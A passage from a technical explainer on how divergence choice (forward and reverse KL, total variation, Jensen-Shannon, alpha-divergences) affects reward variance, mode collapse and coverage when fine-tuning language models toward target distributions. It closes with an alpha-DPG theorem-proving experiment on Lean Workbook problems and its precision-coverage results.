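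Estimating Z from a small group of samples has a similar effect. Kruszewski and colleagues sampled four proofs per problem, so their estimated ratios could never exceed 4, and by their printed formulas a limit of 10 on p/π − 1 would never apply. Yet they report that forward KL and similar divergences were unstable without clipping, which is hard to reconcile with this bound unless the unstable runs estimated Z in some other way.

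**A separate sampling model.** Like Parshakova and colleagues, Khalifa and colleagues sample from a second model, q, and replace it only when the policy has become better. Here q starts as a copy of the base model, and each text receives the weight P(x)/q(x). To compare the two models, they estimate the forward KL of both models from the samples of q:

KL(p‖π) = −log Z + (1/Z) E_q[ (P(x)/q(x)) log(P(x)/π(x)) ].

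Training copies the policy into q if the policy's estimate is lower than q's. The expected gradient is unchanged, but the variance of the weights is now the chi-square divergence of p from q. If the policy stops producing hotel reviews, q still produces them, so training can correct the policy.

A sampling model that never changes would be safest for coverage, but it would never produce hits more often than the base model does. Khalifa and colleagues compared fixed and updated sampling models on the words "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", which they say occur in roughly 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 texts. They trained for 10,000 updates with three random seeds per word. Training converged much faster with the updated sampling model than with the fixed one, and the gap was larger for rarer words. Using total variation instead of forward KL for the check made little difference.

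The check's estimates depend on what q produces. If q almost never produces a certain kind of text, a typical batch does not show that the policy has lost it, and the policy may replace q anyway. The method also requires memory for another copy of the model, which is why Kruszewski and colleagues chose clipping instead.

### Fixed samples and supervised training

If q remains the base model and the target is binary, forward KL training becomes a familiar procedure. Kruszewski and colleagues show this by changing the distribution over which the gradient is averaged:

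−∇KL(p‖π) = E_π[ (p(x)/π(x)) ∇log π(x) ]

= E_a[ (p(x)/a(x)) ∇log π(x) ]

= (1/Z) E_a[ b(x) ∇log π(x) ].

The last line describes supervised training on the base model's texts after discarding those that fail, which is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. All the texts that pass have the same weight, so there are no huge rewards, but when few texts pass, collecting them takes many samples. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, interpret STaR and RAFT, two methods that train a model on its own high-reward outputs, as approximations of forward KL in this sense.

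With several prompts, the answers to each one again need a weight of 1/Z_c, or easy prompts count more. Repeating the procedure with samples from the newly trained model changes the target from the base model's filtered output to the new model's. Unless the trainer corrects for this with weights, anything lost in one round is missing from the next round's training data.

Training on a fixed pool of samples also leads to overfitting. Khalifa and colleagues drew a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". They trained GPT-2 on all but 500 of these and measured the loss on the held-out 500. This loss was lowest when about 56% of the model's outputs contained the word. Further training raised the percentage but also the held-out loss, so the model was memorising its training data.

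The loss on unseen target texts equals the forward KL plus a constant, so 56% was the best result as measured by forward KL, even with true samples from the target. The error term in Kruszewski and colleagues' split helps explain why. At 56% this term is log(1/0.56), or 0.58, so removing every remaining error could lower the divergence by at most 0.58. A slightly worse fit among the permitted texts is enough to cancel that gain. With a larger pool, the best percentage might have been higher.

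### How reverse KL leads to collapse

The reverse KL pseudo-reward, log(p/π), compresses large ratios. A text that the policy underproduces by a factor of 1,000 receives a reward of 6.9 instead of 1,000, which removes most of the variance. But the limits given earlier imply that a neglected text's expected contribution to the update approaches zero, and that the penalty for an overproduced text is unbounded.

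The film and hotel reviews also show how these two properties combine, this time with a scalar target that has a reward of 1 for the word "amazing" and β = 0.1. Texts without the word still have 4% of the target's probability, so reverse KL is finite. The last two columns show the expected updates when the policy has one logit for each kind of text.

| Kind of text | Target | Policy | Forward KL update | Reverse KL update |
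|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review with "amazing" | 0.478 | 0.400 | +0.08 | +0.67 |
| Hotel review with "amazing" | 0.478 | 0.0005 | +0.48 | +0.004 |
| Text without "amazing" | 0.043 | 0.5995 | −0.56 | −0.68 |

Both rules reduce the share of texts without the word, but the hotel reviews gain most under forward KL, because they are furthest below their target, while the film reviews gain most under reverse KL. This happens because the heavily penalised texts lower the average reward, as in the earlier example with four texts, and the policy samples film reviews often. Their logit therefore rises 160 times as fast as that of the hotel reviews, although they are already close to their target share. They soon exceed that share, and the policy writes almost nothing else. Go and colleagues also attribute the low diversity they observed with RKL-DPG to large penalties where p is small, which drive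 the policy into the regions where p is large.

The exact gradient of reverse KL still raises the probability of the hotel reviews, so a flexible policy that followed it would eventually recover, but this can take a long time. Suppose only the two kinds of review remain, with a target of 50% each, and training follows the expected updates in small steps at the same learning rate for both divergences. If the hotel reviews start at 1%, raising them to 25% takes 4.3 units of training time with forward KL and 15 with reverse KL. If they start at one in a million, it takes 13.5 units with forward KL and about 39,000 with reverse KL. For nearly all of those 39,000 units, the reverse KL stays close to 0.69, its value when the policy omits half of the target, and the training curve looks flat.

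These times assume exact gradients. With samples, training with forward KL also depends on sampling a first hotel review. At a probability of one in a million, a hotel review would appear in about one of every 3,900 batches of 258 samples. Forward KL would then give it a reward of 500,000, or 10 with clipping, while reverse KL would give it 13. In practice, neither method can easily restore texts the policy has almost stopped producing. Forward KL has the greatest advantage earlier, when the neglected texts still appear occasionally and a large reward for each can keep them from disappearing.

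### Binary targets and small β

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that a binary target is unusable as a direct objective because a language model's reverse KL to it is always infinite. A policy that fails once in a million answers has the same infinite divergence as one that fails half of the time.

The scalar target, with β above 0, keeps the divergence finite. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, it is

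p_β(x) = a(x)/(Z + ε) if x passes, and e^(−1/β) a(x)/(Z + ε) if x fails,

where ε = (1 − Z) e^(−1/β). At the start of training, the rewards of a text that passes and one that fails then differ by exactly 1/β.

The share of failed texts in this target is ε/(Z + ε), which is also its total variation distance from the binary target, as Kruszewski and colleagues show. How small β must be therefore depends on Z. At β = 0.1 the share is 4% for "amazing" but 85% for "Wikileaks", so a policy that matched the target would include "Wikileaks" in only 15% of its texts. Raising this to 99% requires lowering β to about 0.06.

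As β approaches zero, the scalar target approaches the binary one, and the forward KL between them, KL(p‖p_β) = log(1 + ε/Z), goes to zero. But the reverse KL from the scalar target to the binary one, KL(p_β‖p), is infinite for every positive β, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out. The targets converge, but the training objective doesn't settle into a usable reverse KL to the binary target. Its gradient shows what happens instead:

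∇KL(π‖p_β) = −(1/β) E_π[ b(x) ∇log π(x) ] + E_π[ log(π(x)/a(x)) ∇log π(x) ].

The first term raises the share of texts that pass, and the second keeps the policy close to the base model. Only the first grows as β falls, so Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that minimising reverse KL becomes closer to plain reward maximisation, even though the target preserves the base model's diversity.

Raising the pass rate by Δ lowers the divergence by Δ/β. For a policy that nearly always passes, dropping half of its correct answers raises the divergence by about 0.69. A parameter change that does both lowers the divergence overall whenever Δ is greater than 0.69β. This requires a gain of 7 percentage points in the pass rate at β = 0.1, but only 0.07 points at β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used. A perfectly flexible policy could improve its pass rate without dropping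 any correct answers, so *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* attributes collapse to mis-specified policy families.

At β = 0 the second term has no weight, so a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that preserves every correct answer of the base model. The objective neither favours nor opposes collapse, but the updates are uneven. With one logit per answer, the logit of a correct answer rises in proportion to how often the policy already gives that answer. In the film and hotel example, the logit for film reviews would rise 800 times as fast as the one for hotel reviews. Once almost every answer passes, the gradient vanishes and the proportions stop changing.

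### One Gaussian and two peaks

Textbooks usually explain the two KL divergences with a different example, which has a single Gaussian policy (a bell curve with an adjustable mean and width) and a target with two separate peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues reproduce it in a small simulation, where the Gaussian settles on one peak under reverse KL and spreads over both under forward KL.

Suppose the peaks are equally large Gaussians centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best single Gaussian under forward KL has the same mean and variance as the target, so it is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 3.2. It covers both peaks but puts about 25% of its probability in the gap between −1 and 1, where the target has only 2%. Reverse KL penalises that mismatch heavily, so its best single Gaussian closely matches one of the peaks.

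| Fitted Gaussian | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, over both peaks | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow, on one peak | 8.3 | 0.69 |

The picture depends on the policy having only one peak. No mean and width reproduce the target, so the policy must either miss part of it or give too much probability to outcomes that are unlikely under it, and the divergence determines which. When GX-Chen and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a distribution that had a separate adjustable probability for each outcome, both divergences led to a policy with both peaks. Collapse under reverse KL can therefore happen either because the policy family cannot represent the target or because it can, but neglected texts recover slowly. A later section covers whether large language models are restricted enough for the Gaussian picture to apply to them.

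## Total variation and Jensen-Shannon: outliers and noise near the target

Forward KL can give a single sample a reward of many thousands, and reverse KL has no limit on its penalties. Total variation (TV) rewards are always +½ or −½, while Jensen-Shannon (JS) limits penalties and reduces large rewards to roughly their logarithm. A few unusual samples therefore cannot dominate an update, but texts to which the policy gives too little probability are also reinforced less. TV has another drawback when the policy is near the target, because its rewards stay the same size while those of the other three divergences shrink to zero.

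### Total variation and outliers

The TV reward depends only on the sign of p(x) − π(x). Before the baseline is subtracted, each text in a batch of 258 supplies exactly 1/258 of the total absolute reward, however extreme its ratio p(x)/π(x) is. An error in the ratio matters only if it moves the ratio across 1. For example, if β is 0.1 and a reward model scores a text one point too high, the text's ratio becomes about 22,000 times too large. Its forward KL reward grows by about the same factor, but its TV reward changes by at most 1.

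This protects individual updates but doesn't correct the target. If the reward model overrates gibberish in general, the target includes gibberish, and a policy that matches the target will produce it whichever divergence is used to train it.

The film and hotel reviews from the previous section show how TV and JS affect a large, correct reward. Each kind should make up half of the output, but the policy writes film reviews containing "amazing" 40% of the time and hotel reviews containing it 0.05% of the time. The JS figures omit the factor ½, as before.

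| | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a film review | +0.25 | +0.12 | +0.50 |
| Reward for a hotel review | +999 | +6.2 | +0.50 |
| Reward for a text without the word | −1 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 22 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Hotel reviews' share of the variance | 99.9% | 12% | 0.07% |
| Expected update, film reviews | +0.10 | +0.19 | +0.24 |
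| Expected update, hotel reviews | +0.50 | +0.003 | +0.0003 |
| Expected update, texts without the word | −0.60 | −0.20 | −0.24 |

Under TV and JS, one hotel review no longer determines the whole update, so both rules reliably reduce the share of texts without the word. But the expected update for hotel reviews is about 150 times smaller under JS than under forward KL, and about 1,700 times smaller under TV. The smaller updates come from ignoring the size of the ratio. Under TV, a text that the policy produces 45 times too rarely, like text 2 in the earlier four-text example, gets the same reward as one that is only 1% too rare.

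TV can also lose most of its signal. Suppose the film reviews have grown from 40% to 60% of the output, while the hotel reviews are still at 0.05%. The film reviews now exceed their target share, so they receive a reward of −½, the same as the texts without the word. Since 99.95% of the samples now have this reward, the baseline is −0.4995 and cancels nearly all of it. No expected update is larger than 0.0005, although 40% of the policy's output still lacks the required word. At the same point, JS lowers the logit of the texts without the word by 0.15.

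This is because TV equals the policy's total excess over the target, Σ max(π(x) − p(x), 0). Moving probability from forbidden texts to film reviews that are already too frequent leaves this total unchanged. In this simple example, exact TV updates would hold the film reviews at 50% and leave nearly half of the output wrong until the hotel reviews had grown. A real model writes many kinds of text, which reach their target shares at different times, so its training is unlikely to stall this sharply.

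### Smooth divergences near the target

When the policy is close to the target, the choice among forward KL, reverse KL and JS hardly matters. To see why, write the ratio π(x)/p(x) as 1 + δ(x), where δ is the policy's relative error on a text. If the generator f has a second derivative at 1, then for small δ

f(1 + δ) ≈ f′(1) δ + ½ f″(1) δ².

The average of δ over texts drawn from the target is zero, because both distributions sum to 1. The first term therefore disappears from the divergence:

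D_f(π‖p) ≈ ½ f″(1) E_p[δ²].

The same expansion gives the pseudo-reward:

−f′(1 + δ) ≈ −f′(1) − f″(1) δ.

The baseline removes the constant −f′(1), which leaves −f″(1)(π/p − 1). Every smooth divergence therefore rewards texts in proportion to their relative error, and only the factor f″(1) differs. It is 1 for both KL divergences and ½ for JS, or ¼ if JS is defined with a leading ½. Changing the learning rate compensates for this difference.

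Near the target, the variance of the reward is about f″(1)² E_p[δ²], or 2 f″(1) D_f(π‖p), so training reduces the noise as it reduces the divergence. This is also true of forward KL, whose variance can be very large far from the target but vanishes as the policy approaches it.

This is an old result in information geometry. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, apply it to student models that learn to imitate a teacher's next-token probabilities. They conclude that the choice of divergence affects the student only if the two models differ significantly, for example because the student starts far from the teacher or cannot represent the teacher's probabilities.

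The expansion is also useful in reinforcement learning, where trainers often want to keep the policy close to the older policy that generated the samples. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) approximates the JS divergence between these two policies by the variance of their probability ratio, and regulates this variance across the batch instead of clipping individual ratios. The paper also tabulates f″(1) and the corresponding variance approximation for different divergences.

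The approximation holds only when the relative error is small on every text, which a small divergence does not guarantee. Zucchet and Linderman stress the same point for tokens. Suppose that a text has a probability of 0.001 under the target and 0.00001 under the policy, and that all other texts have the same relative probabilities under both. The forward KL is only 0.004, yet the text's reward is 99 under forward KL, 4.6 under reverse KL and 3.9 under JS. The approximation would give 0.99 for both KLs and 0.5 for JS.

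The condition is stricter for long texts, because the ratio for a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each token's probability is 1% too high or too low, with independent signs, a text of 1,024 tokens typically has a ratio about 30% away from 1. If all the errors have the same sign, the ratio is off by a factor of almost 27,000. Two divergences can therefore be nearly equivalent when a trainer applies them token by token, as in Zucchet and Linderman's setting, and still produce very different rewards for whole texts.

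### Noise in total variation near the target

The expansion does not apply to TV, because TV's generator has no second derivative at 1. The TV reward is ±½ however close the policy is to the target. Its variance is ¼ − m², where m is the mean reward, so the variance is close to ¼ when the policy overproduces and underproduces texts about equally often.

Consider a policy that gives half of the target's texts 1% too much probability and the other half 1% too little:

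| Divergence | Reward if 1% too frequent | Reward if 1% too rare | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.0099 | +0.0101 | 0.010 |
| Reverse KL | −0.0100 | +0.0101 | 0.010 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −0.0050 | +0.0050 | 0.005 |
| Total variation | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.500 |

In this example, the TV rewards and the useful part of the TV update are both about 50 times as large as they are for KL, so a learning rate 50 times smaller would make the updates almost identical. But the right learning rate changes during training, and when the errors have fallen to 0.1%, TV needs a rate 500 times smaller than KL does. With a constant rate, the TV updates do not shrink, and the policy keeps overshooting the target by a distance that depends on the rate.

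TV-DPG performed weakly on a task where the base model was already close to the target, and Go and colleagues blame noisy TV rewards. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. They used a constant learning rate after warm-up, but their optimizer, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. As Zucchet and Linderman note, this makes Adam almost insensitive to the overall scale of a loss, so it should remove part of the difference between TV and the other divergences.

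TV discards the size of each error, and Adam cannot restore it. Suppose that 90% of the policy's texts are within 0.1% of their target probability and the other 10% are off by 10%. The texts that are almost right account for less than 0.1% of the reward's variance under either KL, but about 90% under TV, so most of the noise under TV comes from texts that hardly need correcting.

Errors in the partition function Z can turn TV rewards into penalties, and they do the most harm near the target, where many ratios are close to 1. In the example with 1% errors, an estimate of Z that is 2% too high puts every ratio below 1. Every text then receives a reward of −½, the baseline cancels these rewards, and training stops. Under a smooth divergence, the same mistake lowers all the rewards by nearly the same amount, and the baseline removes this shift.

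A 2% error is realistic if the estimate of Z averages all samples since the start of training, as in f-DPG. For a word that occurs in 1 of 1,000 texts, the first 100,000 samples from the base model give an estimate with a typical error of 10%. Another 900,000 samples from a nearly perfect policy would still leave an error of about 1%. Go and colleagues compared estimated values of Z with exact ones, but their test would hardly have revealed this problem because the policy started far from its target. Discarding the early samples would help near the target.

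### Jensen-Shannon is damped but not bounded

The JS reward, log(1 + p/π) − log 2, cannot fall below −log 2, or about −0.69. It has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. For a required word that the base model uses in 1 of 1,000 texts, the first rewards for a text with the word are:

| Divergence | Reward for a hit |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1,000 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 6.2 |
| Total variation | 0.5 |

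If the word were ten times rarer, the forward KL reward would be ten times larger, but the JS reward would increase by only 2.3.

For texts that the policy overproduces, p/π is small and log(1 + p/π) is close to p/π, so JS behaves almost like forward KL and lacks the unlimited penalties that contribute to collapse under reverse KL. For texts that the policy neglects, log(1 + p/π) is close to log(p/π), so JS behaves almost like reverse KL and is nearly as slow to recover texts that the policy has almost stopped producing.

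The JS divergence never exceeds log 2, or 2 log 2 without the factor ½. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that the reward has no such limit, and they recommend smoothing to keep it finite. In their own method, the reward cannot become very large anyway, because each group has 16 samples, so any category that appears has an estimated share of at least 1/16. If its target share is one third, its reward is at most 0.58 in their version, which keeps the factor ½.

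Very large JS rewards are also rare when the trainer computes the ratios exactly. The ratio p/π averages 1 under the policy, so on average at most one sample in c has a ratio of c or more. A reward above 13 requires a ratio of almost 900,000, so it occurs at most about once in 900,000 samples.

The variance of the JS reward does have a limit. For every ratio r = p/π,

log²(1 + r) ≤ 0.65 r.

Since r averages 1 over the policy's texts, the right side averages at most 0.65. The variance of log(1 + r), and hence of the JS reward, is therefore at most 0.65, and the standard deviation is at most 0.81, for every policy and every target. Under forward KL, the standard deviation for "Wikileaks" was 354 at the start of training. As explained earlier, this difference only matters once the policy has learned some kinds of hit but not others.

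### The link to adversarial training

JS became important for generative models through generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 and which first became known for generating images. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability d(x) that a sample x comes from the real data. If both sources are equally common, the best possible discriminator is

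d(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + π(x)),

where p is the distribution of the data and π that of the generator. In the original version, the generator tries to raise −log(1 − d(x)). With the best discriminator, this equals log(1 + p(x)/π(x)), which is the JS reward plus log 2. Improving the generator against a perfect discriminator therefore reduces the JS divergence.

Kulkarni and colleagues describe the same link for GAIL, a method that uses a discriminator to train an agent to imitate an expert. A GAN needs a discriminator because it has samples from p but cannot compute p(x). In f-DPG, the trainer can compute the target's score for any text, so it can compute the ratio p/π without a second network whose estimates could be wrong.

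TV also measures how well a classifier can tell whether a text came from p or π. If both sources are equally likely, the best possible classifier is right with probability ½ + ½ TV(π, p), so at a TV of 0.1 it is right 55% of the time.

### Bounded losses for noisy training data

TV has a longer history in supervised training, where the trainer has texts from the target distribution but some are faulty. Training usually minimises the negative log-probability of these texts, which also minimises forward KL. This forces the model to give some probability to every training text, including the faulty ones. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) argues that a few invalid texts can therefore change a model's behaviour considerably. Its remedy, loss truncation, drops the training texts with the highest loss, up to a fixed share of the data.

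TV gives these texts less weight automatically. Adding ½ to the TV reward changes nothing in the expected gradient, and makes the reward 1 for texts the model underproduces and 0 for the others. If the samples come from the target instead of the model, each text needs an extra factor of π/p. A training text therefore has the weight

π(x)/p(x) if π(x) < p(x), and 0 otherwise,

whereas under forward KL every training text has a weight of 1. A text that the model finds far less likely than the data suggest thus has almost no influence. The model can also ignore faulty texts cheaply. If they make up 1% of the data and the model reproduces the rest in the right proportions, its TV distance from the data is only 0.01, while its forward KL is infinite.

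The weight contains p(x), which is unknown when the trainer has only examples. In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) therefore work token by token, replacing the unknown next-token distribution with one that puts all its probability on the token in the training text. The TV distance between this distribution and the model's is 1 − π(token), a loss that never exceeds 1.

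However, the average of this loss is not the TV distance from the true distribution, and the two have different minima. If the next token is "yes" in 60% of the data and "no" in 40%, the loss is lowest when the model always writes "yes". Used alone, this loss would cause the kind of collapse that a target distribution is supposed to prevent.

Ji and colleagues introduce a constant γ, between 0 and 1, and multiply each token's log-probability gradient by

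π/(γ + (1 − γ)π),

where π is the model's probability for that token. At γ = 1 this gives the loss 1 − π, and at γ = 0 it gives ordinary training. At γ = 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.91, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a weight of 0.01. The best value was about 0.1 for translation from German to English but only about 0.00001 for writing stories, where many continuations are reasonable. At that value, a token with a probability of 0.001 keeps 99% of its weight, so the method differs from ordinary training only for extremely unlikely tokens.

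One test used BART, a language model from Facebook, trained on Gigaword, a summarisation dataset with many faulty reference summaries. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the references, rose from 35.70 with the usual loss to 36.24 with the method, compared with 35.85 for loss truncation. The gain is statistically significant but small. On stories, the method also slightly increased the variety of word sequences, so with a small γ it did not cause collapse.

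Human preference data can also be wrong, because annotators sometimes mark the worse of two answers as the better one. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) replaces KL with the Hölder divergence to limit the influence of these mislabelled pairs in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

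In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) show when a bounded loss helps and when it does harm. They fine-tuned models on example solutions, using either the usual loss, −log π, or the bounded loss, 1 − π. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already seen much mathematics, averaged 22.67% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with the usual loss and 36.51% with the bounded one. Ignoring all tokens with a probability below 0.2 raised accuracy with the usual loss to 38.16%. The gain therefore seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens rather than from any special property of TV. These benchmarks measure accuracy, so they would not reveal a loss of variety.

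The result reversed on puzzles made of large letters drawn with keyboard characters, which the models had probably not seen before. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.20% of them after training with the usual loss and none after training with the bounded loss. Before training, the average probability of a token in the example solutions was about 0.8 in mathematics but only 0.01 in the puzzles. At a probability of 0.01, the bounded loss's gradient on the correct token's logit is a hundredth of the usual loss's, so training does little to raise the probability of tokens the model still has to learn.

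A bounded reward has the same limitation in f-DPG. It reduces the influence of any sample with an extreme ratio, even when the ratio is correct and the policy has neglected that part of the target, as with the hotel reviews.

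## Alpha-divergences, tested on theorem proving

Forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen-Shannon each make a fixed compromise between reinforcing neglected texts and penalising bad ones. The alpha-divergences are a family of f-divergences with an adjustable parameter, α, that moves the compromise gradually from forward to reverse KL. (From here on, α means this parameter, not the learning rate.) Kruszewski and colleagues used the family in f-DPG, called the result α-DPG, and trained a theorem prover with it, which let them measure both how often the model's proofs were right and how many different problems it could solve.

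### The family and its rewards

For α between 0 and 1, the generator is

f(t) = (t^α − αt − (1 − α)) / (α(α − 1)),

and the divergence simplifies to

D_α(π‖p) = (1 − Σ π(x)^α p(x)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)).

The α-divergence approaches the forward KL as α goes to 0 and the reverse KL as α goes to 1. At α = ½ it is symmetric in π and p and equals 2 Σ (√π(x) − √p(x))², which is the squared Hellinger distance up to a constant factor. For 0 < α < 1 it never exceeds 1/(α(1 − α)), so it stays finite even if the policy cannot produce some texts that the target allows or can produce texts that the target excludes.

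Papers use different conventions for α. In *APO* (2025), which applies alpha-divergences to preference optimisation, α = 1 is forward KL and α = 0 is reverse KL, so α = 0.25 there corresponds to α = 0.75 here.

The pseudo-reward is

R(x) = ((p/π)^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α).

The table shows it for a text the policy produces 100 times too rarely, one the policy produces 100 times too often, and one the target excludes.

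| α | p/π = 100 | p/π = 0.01 | Excluded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | 99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 40.8 | −1.29 | −1.33 |
| 0.5 | 18 | −1.8 | −2 |
| 0.75 | 8.6 | −2.7 | −4 |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | −3.7 | −10 |
| 0.999 | 4.62 | −4.59 | −1,000 |
| 1 (reverse KL) | 4.61 | −4.61 | −∞ |

Raising α reduces the largest rewards and increases the penalties, most of all for excluded texts. α makes no difference close to the target, because f″(1) = 1 for every α.

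Kruszewski and colleagues drop the factor 1/(1 − α) and clip the remaining (p/π)^(1−α) − 1 at 10. Clipping affects only texts whose ratio p/π is above 11 at α = 0, about 24 at α = 0.25, 121 at α = 0.5 and 14,641 at α = 0.75, so it matters mainly for low α. Without clipping, they report instability at α of about 0.5 or less. The theoretical boundary is also 0.5, because p/π averages at most 1 under the policy, which keeps the variance of (p/π)^(1−α) at or below 1 when α is at least 0.5. For smaller α, the variance has no upper bound.

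### Values of α just below 1

With a binary target, a value of α just below 1 makes α-DPG nearly equivalent to plain reward maximisation. Adding 1 to the rescaled reward gives (p/π)^(1−α) without changing the expected gradient. At α = 0.999 the exponent is 0.001, so a correct proof with a ratio p/π between 0.01 and 100 gets a reward between 0.995 and 1.005, and a wrong proof gets 0. The reward is therefore almost exactly the checker's verdict, b(x), and the preference for neglected proofs affects only the third decimal place.

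A closer approximation for correct proofs is 1 − (1 − α) log(π/p). RLHF with a binary reward uses b(x) − β log(π/a). On correct proofs, log(π/p) and log(π/a) differ only by a constant, so an α of 0.999 resembles a β of 0.001, except that RLHF also penalizes wrong proofs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes the two approaches as complementary, since α changes the divergence but keeps the target fixed, while β changes the target but keeps reverse KL.

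The divergence itself shows the same shift. For any α between 0 and 1, Kruszewski and colleagues prove that

D_α(π‖p) = (1 − π(A)^α) / (α(1 − α)) + π(A)^α D_α(π_A‖p),

where π(A) is again the share of the policy's output that is correct and π_A is that correct output alone. As α approaches 1, the error term on the left grows without limit, while the shape term on the right stays finite if the policy can produce every correct answer. In their three-answer example from earlier, forward KL preferred the balanced policy, which is wrong 34% of the time, to the lopsided one, which is wrong 10% of the time. That preference reverses at an α of about 0.29. At α = 0.99 the balanced policy has a divergence of 34.1 and the lopsided one only 10.3.

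### The Lean experiment

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had already fine-tuned to write Lean proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues took 10,000 solvable problems from a public collection, the Lean Workbook, and held out 200 for testing. The target for each problem was the base model's distribution over proofs, restricted to proofs that Lean accepts. Each α-DPG run made 200 updates, with four sampled proofs for each of 128 problems per update.

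The effect of α depends on the groups of four, because the same four proofs are also used to estimate Z for their problem. Suppose n of them are correct and have equal ratios of target score to policy probability. By the published formulas, the estimated p/π is then 4/n for each correct proof, and the gap in reward between a correct and a wrong proof is (4/n)^(1−α). Compared with plain reward maximisation, where the gap is always 1, a problem with one correct proof therefore counts four times as much at α = 0, 2.8 times as much at α = 0.25, and about the same at α = 0.999.

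If all four proofs are correct, plain reward maximisation does not update the policy. A low α still raises the probability of proofs that have become rarer, relative to the others, than they were in the base model. Low α thus gives harder problems more weight and keeps the balance among correct proofs closer to the base model's. Capping the estimated ratios at 4 makes both effects weaker than they would be under the exact forward KL.

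The main baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with its group's average. Kruszewski and colleagues ran a corrected version that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, once without a KL penalty and once with a strong one (β = 0.1). RLOO, ReMax and GPG are similar methods that differ mainly in their reward baseline and scaling. Two other methods are designed to preserve variety: Pass@k training rewards groups in which at least one answer is correct, and the "unlikeliness" reward gives a bonus to correct proofs to which the policy assigns low probability.

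For the test, each model wrote 256 proofs per problem. The measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k proofs is correct, which for a problem with c correct proofs out of n is estimated as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k proofs from n. Pass@1 is simply the share of correct proofs and measures precision. Pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one correct proof and measures coverage. A policy that matched the target would have no need to trade one for the other, since every proof it wrote would be correct on every problem that the base model can solve.

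### Precision and coverage

The table lists the results in order of pass@1. The last column gives the entropy of the premises (the known lemmas that a proof cites), a measure of variety.

| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 | 4.27 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
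| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.1 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 3.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 | 3.68 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.95 | 68.7 | 84.5 | 3.19 |
| ReMax | 69.6 | 84.5 | 2.92 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.7 | 86.0 | 3.16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.98 | 69.8 | 83.5 | 2.88 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
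| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.4 | 81.5 | 2.85 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 | 2.45 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.99 | 70.6 | 82.5 | 2.74 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 | 2.54 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.995 | 72.0 | 82.5 | 2.59 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.3 | 83.5 | 2.69 |

Raising α from 0 to 0.999 adds about ten points of precision and removes about six points of coverage. At α of 0.995 and above, α-DPG matches the precision of the reinforcement learning methods, as expected, because it approximates plain reward maximisation at these values. Coverage is highest at α = 0.25, where α-DPG solves 177 of the 200 problems, compared with 173 for the base model and 162 for GRPO without a penalty.

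The 15-problem gap between α = 0.25 and GRPO is substantial, but the four-problem gap between α = 0.25 and the base model is small compared with the noise. Coverage falls from 86.0% at α = 0.96 to 81.5% at 0.97, then rises to 83.5% at 0.98, and no theory predicts such jumps. The experiment therefore supports the general trend much better than it supports any particular value of α. It also gives no reason to prefer α = 0.25 to ordinary forward KL, since the two differ by one problem.

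No setting is best for every k. GRPO without a penalty is far ahead of the base model at k = 1, but the base model overtakes it by k = 16. The model trained with α = 0.25 does better than the base model at every k tested, and better than the unlikeliness reward from k = 4 onwards. With α of 0.75 or more, the base model catches up at large k.

Kruszewski and colleagues emphasise that most α-DPG models lie on or near the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. In the table, the frontier consists of α = 0.25, 0.75, 0.96 and 0.997. However, α-DPG had 13 models that could reach the frontier, while most other methods had only one. Several baselines come close. The unlikeliness reward does about as well as α = 0.9, and GRPO with a strong penalty has slightly more coverage than the base model and five points more precision.

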